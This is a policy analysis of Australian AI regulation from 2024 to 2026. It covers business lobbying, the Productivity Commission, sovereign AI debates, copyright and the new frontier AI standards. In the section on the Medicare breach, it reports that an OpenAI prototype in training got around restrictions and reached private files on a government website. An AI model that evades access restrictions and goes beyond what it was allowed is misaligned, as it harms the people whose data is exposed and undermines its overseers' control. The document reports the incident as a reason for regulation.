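International comparisons are less clear. The Commission concluded that individual Australians used AI about as much as people in similar countries, but that Australian businesses were behind. In a survey of 21 countries, 49% of Australians had used AI in the previous year, just above the average of 48%. A Deloitte survey of employees and students in 13 countries found that Australians used AI less than the Asia-Pacific average and less than New Zealanders.

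Measures of AI adoption also vary. The Commission cited an estimate that 68% of Australian businesses had adopted AI by March 2023, which is hard to reconcile with the much lower figure for small firms two years later. Differences in definitions or in the businesses surveyed probably explain much of the gap.

The Commission said it was uncertain how strongly Australia's low AI adoption and investment were related to policy. It suggested that the country's generally low business investment might partly explain them. The United States receives by far the most AI investment and has no broad federal AI law, which fits the business argument, but it also has the largest AI companies and much more venture capital.

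A comparison with the United Kingdom and Canada, which are closer to Australia's size, gives less support to the idea that regulation is the main problem. *Australia Lags Behind UK and Canada on Sovereign AI Capability* (International Business Times, September 2026) reported experts' warnings about Australia's limited investment in supercomputing and its reliance on foreign cloud services. Neither the United Kingdom nor Canada had passed a broad AI law when the Commission compared national laws in December 2025. Australia's shortage of public computing power would therefore need another explanation, such as government funding.

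Private investors were more enthusiastic by late 2026. The Queenslander's *Tech companies fight to convince Aussies of benefits* (2026) reported in October that Firmus, an Australian AI infrastructure company, expected to list on the stock exchange that month with a market value of about $44 billion, which is separate from the amount it had spent on data centres. Supporters could see the listing as evidence that the government's decision ten months earlier to drop the guardrails had helped, although forecasters were already predicting rapid growth in data centres while the guardrails were still planned.

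Local opposition, unrelated to the pause on AI rules, was a more immediate obstacle to building data centres. Residents of Lane Cove, in Sydney, successfully campaigned against one planned 150 metres from a school, and Victoria stopped companies from building them in residential areas.

### The dispute over sovereign AI

Businesses also disagree about what it would mean for Australia to be competitive. Farquhar's hub would succeed if foreign companies and governments paid to use data centres in Australia. The federal government also wanted companies to train the most capable models there, according to Information Age's *'Matter of urgency'* (2026).

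Some local technology companies thought this would leave Australia too dependent on the United States. Hendry (2026) reported in *'Get serious' on sovereign AI, tech leaders urge Canberra* that they and other AI experts told a Senate committee in October that the government should build domestic capability from the ground up, instead of relying solely on American companies to train models in Australia. They wanted the government to buy from local suppliers in the national interest, even if that meant bypassing free trade agreements.

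Two data-centre companies made similar arguments in submissions reported by The Queenslander. ResetData said Australia needed enough local infrastructure and skills to run important systems under its own control, and could not create them quickly in an emergency. Macquarie Technology said national control depended on a data centre's ownership and on access in a crisis, as well as on its location. Both companies would benefit if the government favoured local suppliers, but their point shows a limit of Farquhar's plan. A digital embassy would bring construction and revenue to Australia but leave the data under another country's law.

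The opposing view is that Australia cannot afford to compete with the largest developers. *Why Australia shouldn't try to build its own AI* (Shen, 2026) argued that the country could not "brute force" its way to the most advanced AI. The Productivity Commission also expected most of the economic benefits to come from using models rather than training them. On that view, a small accounting firm that uses an American model well may raise productivity more than an Australian model with few customers.

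Australia could still seek control over some parts of AI without building everything itself. The Tech Policy Design Institute's *Expanding AI Sovereignty to AI Agency* (2026) criticised the debate for treating sovereignty as all or nothing, and proposed assessing 103 separate capabilities. For instance, a country might decide it needs secure computing for its hospitals but can safely import a general-purpose chatbot.

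Telecompaper's *Australian AI committee backs data centre investment and local compute* reported that Parliament's Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence supported data centres and the training of advanced models in Australia, but wanted to reserve some computing capacity for domestic use and impose conditions on the companies doing the training. Those conditions would raise the cost of investing in Australia, so the committee was counting on the companies to invest anyway.

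## How far business support shaped government policy

Business groups asked the government to pause the guardrails, and the government dropped them within four months of the Commission's interim report. Lobbying could explain the decision, but the Commission had reached a similar view before the 2025 campaign began, ministers had other reasons to drop the guardrails, and technology companies failed to win the change to copyright law they wanted at the same time.

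### The campaign before and after the interim report

The Business Council of Australia called for a light-touch approach in November 2024, two months after the department proposed the guardrails. A Senate committee gave the opposite advice that month. Its *Final report* (Parliament of Australia, 2024) recommended a dedicated law on high-risk AI for the whole economy, the most far-reaching of the department's three options, and said the law should name general-purpose models as high-risk. In their *Dissenting report*, opposition senators McGrath and Reynolds wanted AI policy to protect national security, intellectual property and democratic institutions without limiting the opportunities AI offered.

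The government did not reply to the committee until 1 April 2026, four months after it abandoned the guardrails. In its reply, the Australian Government (2026) compared AI to electricity, another general-purpose technology. The comparison only partly supports relying on existing law, because governments apply general laws to people who use electricity but also set specific safety rules for the companies that supply it.

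Business stepped up its campaign in mid-2025, with the Business Council's AI agenda in June, Farquhar's speech in July and the council's claim of support from nearly 30 industry groups in August. The Treasurer's Economic Reform Roundtable later that month gave business leaders a chance to press ministers directly, though union leaders also attended. The campaign extended beyond the guardrails, with four business bodies issuing a joint statement against a report on AI by Jobs and Skills Australia, the government's workforce adviser.

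Business clearly had access to the government and a consistent message. But ministers had also heard the opposite message from a parliamentary committee, unions and many researchers, and access does not explain why they preferred the business message.

### Whether business captured the Commission

The Australian Council of Trade Unions (ACTU) said the Commission had "swallowed the arguments" of multinational companies. The Greens and Digital Rights Watch, which campaigns for civil liberties online, made much the same criticism.

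The Commission was already arguing for relying first on existing law before the 2025 campaign, so the campaign was not the source of its position. It made the argument in research papers dated January 2024, eight months before the department proposed the guardrails, and again in its submission on them later that year. Technology companies were lobbying on AI before 2024, however, so the papers do not rule out earlier business influence.

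The Commission's economic remit is a simpler explanation. Economists looking for ways to raise productivity will pay close attention to the cost of new rules, so they can reach the same conclusion as business without being persuaded by it. Critics could still object to the government giving an economic adviser so much weight on a question about safety, but that is a complaint about its choice of adviser.

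The changes between the Commission's two reports do not fit the capture theory well either. In the final report, the Commission made it slightly easier to justify an AI-specific rule, named fourteen opponents of the pause alongside the ten business and industry supporters, and retreated from the copyright change that technology companies wanted. The Australian Financial Markets Association, which represents banks and other firms that trade in financial markets, praised the Commission's response to consultation. This shows that one industry body was satisfied, but it is weak evidence of how far submissions changed the Commission's views.

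Business support probably mattered more to ministers than to the Commission. A government that drops its own safety policy because large companies dislike it is easy to criticise. The decision is much easier to defend when an independent body has recommended a pause, and easier still when employers have promised that it will help productivity.

### Trump, a new minister and other countries

Ed Husic, who proposed the guardrails as minister, blames fear of Donald Trump for the government's retreat. His explanation is plausible because the guardrails would have applied to the American companies that make many of the leading models, and the Trump administration had objected to foreign regulation of American technology firms.

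But the government was willing to upset those firms on other issues. It went ahead with its ban on social media accounts for children under 16, which applies mainly to American platforms and took effect eight days after the National AI Plan was released. It refused to weaken copyright law for AI developers. In November 2026, with Trump still in office, it announced binding rules for the companies that build the most capable models. Fear of Trump may have made the guardrails less attractive in 2025, but it cannot explain the government's technology policy as a whole.

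Husic, who had championed the guardrails, had also left the ministry by then. Tim Ayres took over the industry portfolio in May 2025, after the federal election and three months before the interim report. A new minister can drop a predecessor's proposal with less political damage, whether or not business supports it.

The retreat also brought Australia closer to some other countries. The Centre of Excellence for Automated Decision-Making and Society (ADM+S) had called for an overarching AI law, but in a July 2026 commentary it acknowledged that avoiding mandatory guardrails appeared to follow international trends, citing Japan's voluntary guidance as an example. Other governments' choices could therefore have partly influenced the decision, although the Business Council was also comparing Australia with other countries.

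The strongest sign of business influence is that ministers came to use the investment argument. In his speech *AI in Australia's interests*, given at the University of Sydney on 15 July 2026, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said that trying to legislate for every risk would lead to Australia "missing out on investment altogether". Farquhar had made a similar argument a year earlier. Ministers also had their own reasons to want the investment, so they may not have got the argument from business.

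### What the National AI Plan gave business

The National AI Plan of December 2025 adopted much of the approach the Commission and its business supporters wanted. *Keep Australians safe*, a section of the Plan from the Department of Industry, Science and Resources, says agencies and regulators will remain responsible for finding and dealing with AI harms in their own areas, with advice from the new AI Safety Institute.

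Large technology companies could support the institute without accepting the guardrails. Microsoft Australia's national security officer, Mark Anderson, said independent and expert advice would be critical to effective AI rules, according to The Queenslander's *National AI safety hub to manage risks, deliver rewards*. Andrew Charlton, the assistant minister for technology, said the institute would help identify where AI needed more regulation. So the government had dropped the guardrails but left open the possibility of later rules, roughly as the more moderate business groups had asked.

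Ministers continued this approach in 2026. In July, the Attorney-General's Department published safety priorities that included options for changing consumer law to deal with retailers that use surveillance to set prices and AI agents that shop for customers. The priorities also included a framework for automated decisions by federal agencies. This framework could cover schemes like Robodebt, but it would not help a job applicant rejected by a private employer's software.

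### Why technology companies lost on copyright

Farquhar wanted a text and data mining exception, which would let AI developers copy protected works for training without a licence. The Commission considered the idea in its interim report and asked for views on it. Writers, musicians and publishers objected strongly. The government ruled out the exception in October 2025. In December, the Commission advised the government to wait three years before considering any change.

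Part of the difference is that leaving existing law alone gave business what it wanted on the guardrails but denied developers what they wanted on copyright. The Commission gave fairly consistent advice on both questions, telling the government to rely on existing law while it gathered evidence. King (2026) defended that advice in *On AI, Australia is finally asking the right questions*. He wrote that current law supports licensing deals that pay Australian creators, whereas copyright exceptions in other countries face many legal challenges and may not give developers the certainty they want.

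Business was also more divided on copyright, because publishers, broadcasters and record companies own much of the material that developers want to copy. Granting the exception would have taken something of value from one industry to help another. No comparable industry stood to lose money if the government dropped the guardrails.

The people who would lose from a copyright exception were also easier to identify. A novelist can find her book in a training dataset and complain, while someone whose job application a faulty AI system will reject in two years has no reason to join a campaign now. Creators had some support across party lines too, because the two opposition senators who dissented in 2024 had said AI policy should protect intellectual property, among other things.

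In July 2026 Albanese promised that legislation would spell out creators' control over their work, including its price, and called any use without that control "theft". A preference for existing law cannot explain this promise. At the time, Anthropic, a large developer that had signed a memorandum of understanding with the government in April, was pressing for a different outcome. According to Computer Weekly, the company had reportedly warned that its planned investments depended on clarity about copyright and its legal obligations.

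The prospect of losing investment was not always enough to persuade the government. It appeared to work when the main opponents were unions, researchers and civil society groups, but failed when they included other businesses and well-known artists.

The dispute continued after the government's refusal. In November, Anna-Maria Arabia, chief executive of the new Australian Council on AI Strategy, described copyright licensing as the main barrier to training models in Australia. Parliament's Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence disagreed with developers about the remedy and wanted companies to pay creators for training on their work or face penalties, according to Dynamic Business' *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI*.

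### The move back towards legislation in 2026

In March 2026 the government published a set of expectations for large AI data centres. Albanese announced in July that it would make them mandatory as part of a new set of Australian Standards for AI. Operators of large data centres would have to:

- underwrite new power generation and supply at least as much energy as they use;
- pay their full share of the cost of connecting to the grid;
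- minimise their water use and pay for any extra water infrastructure they need.

In return, Albanese promised faster, clearer approvals, which the Business Council had requested in 2025. He also created an Office of AI in his own department to coordinate the standards, and planned to introduce legislation in early 2027.

The July announcement was a smaller change of direction than Information Age's *Govt to introduce AI data centre laws in policy pivot* suggested. The new duties mostly concerned where companies build data centres, what resources they use and whether they pay creators. Albanese did not revive the guardrails or propose safety tests for models. Opposition leader Angus Taylor still objected, telling SBS that the new office would create "more bureaucracy" and slow the adoption of AI.

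In an article published twelve days after the speech, King treated the speech as compatible with the Commission's advice. He argued that data centres, model training and the use of AI each needed their own policy. He supported the government's "review and adapt" approach to uses of AI, and called it naïve to try to cover every harm in one set of laws. He supported national standards for data centres but wanted them targeted, and warned against "knee-jerk regulation" and costly conditions on investment.

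Parliament had doubts about whether existing law was enough. On 20 August, both houses established the Joint Select Committee (Webb, Newcomb and colleagues, *From patchwork to playbook*, 2026), whose remit included the adequacy of existing laws (Baker McKenzie, *Australia charts a new course on AI regulation and policy*, 2026). Unions were asking for much more. In *AI tech pioneers' fears of AI beyond human control* (2026), the ACTU's secretary, Melissa Donnelly, called for licensing and an effective regulator.

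### The Medicare breach and the November standards

In June 2026 an OpenAI model broke into a government website that holds statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026) reports that the model was a prototype in training and got around restrictions to reach a section containing private files. OpenAI did not tell the government until September, when it emailed a general address that staff checked once a day. White's *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations* reports that Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles said the effect on government systems was minor but the delay was unacceptable.

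The government ordered a rapid review that month. On 10 November it released the review's 18 recommendations, accepted all of them and announced safety standards for frontier AI companies, with a regulator to enforce them. Deccan Chronicle's *Australia To Launch AI Safety Regulator After OpenAI's Breach of Government Portal* (2026) reported that Albanese planned the regulator in response to the breach. Albanese had announced mandatory standards two months before OpenAI reported the breach, so the move towards legislation had already begun. But those standards barely covered model behaviour, and the breach gave ministers a concrete reason to add it.

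*Federal government announces new AI safety regulator, new requirements* (Jacqueline So, 2026) lists six duties. Companies would have to secure their systems throughout development and deployment, reduce major risks from their models, report cybersecurity incidents, allow independent assessment, publish safety frameworks and respond as the rules change. These duties overlap with the guardrails but apply to far fewer organisations.

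| | Mandatory guardrails (2024) | Frontier AI standards (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Developers and deployers of high-risk AI | Frontier AI companies operating in Australia |
| Outside scrutiny | Conformity assessment and certificate | Independent assessment of models |
| Notifying government of incidents | Not among the ten duties | Mandatory |
| Rights for people affected by AI decisions | Notice and a way to contest the result | Not among the six duties |
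| Regulator | Undecided | New AI safety regulator |

The Commission's own method could justify at least part of this plan. The review started with a specific harm and checked whether existing arrangements dealt with it. Breaking into a computer is already a crime, but the law was written for people who intend to do it, and it is hard to apply to a model that breaks into one during training. The review recommended that the government consider mandatory reporting and changes to criminal law. The review took about two months, which suggests that agencies can do a narrow gap analysis quickly when ministers treat it as urgent.

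The breach also supports the Gradient Institute's earlier warning that reviewing uses one at a time may miss risks from general-purpose models. No deployer had chosen to use this model on Medicare data. An agency that waited for a business to adopt the system before asking whether the law covered that use would have acted too late.

### How business positions compare with the new plan

OpenAI said it was studying the proposed measures and would work with the government on drafting the legislation. This was more cooperative than demanding that the government rely on existing law. However, OpenAI would have found it hard to refuse because its own model had caused the breach, and it could still argue for weaker duties during the drafting.

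The new plan conflicts most clearly with the Business Council's 2025 position. The council was open to a law on high-risk uses but not to one on general-purpose models. The government now plans to regulate the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models and leave most uses of AI to existing law.

That division suits many of the businesses that supported the pause. None of the six duties would govern how National Australia Bank uses AI to assess a loan, or how a mining company runs an autonomous truck. The new standards could apply to Amazon, however, because it builds its own models as well as using AI.

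The Australian Chamber of Commerce and Industry was still focused on AI adoption a month before the announcement. The Queenslander's *Business lobby looks beyond the hype and risks of AI* (2026) reports that the chamber's submission to the parliamentary inquiry said the conversation needed to move "beyond the hype and risks of AI" towards competition and productivity. The chamber wanted practical guidance for each industry and better training in data and cybersecurity, which small firms would need whether or not OpenAI had to report a breach.

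The ACTU welcomed the plan in *Unions strongly welcome PM’s AI safety regulator and regulation*, saying it had campaigned for legislated protections since 2024 and that the Medicare breach showed companies could not regulate themselves. It also noted that Qantas had announced 850 job cuts the same day as it expanded its use of AI. The new standards would not address that complaint, because it concerns an employer's use of AI, not the safety of a frontier model. On workplace AI, the government has largely kept to existing law, as employers preferred.

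The Joint Select Committee's final report, published later in November, also supported a safety regulator. It recommended that the government encourage employers to consult workers before introducing AI, a milder step than making consultation compulsory. Technology executives who spoke to Dynamic Business for *Data, deepfakes and skills gaps* considered the report a solid start, provided the government acted on it.

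The government still has to turn the November announcement into law. Dynamic Business' *Australia could be first to criminalise AI companies that cause harm* reports that it is also considering making it a crime for an AI company to fail to take reasonable precautions against harm from its models. If the legislation defines a frontier company narrowly, the new duties would apply only to a few large developers, most of them foreign. A broad definition could revive the Commission's 2025 complaint that an unclear technical threshold would catch everyday AI products.
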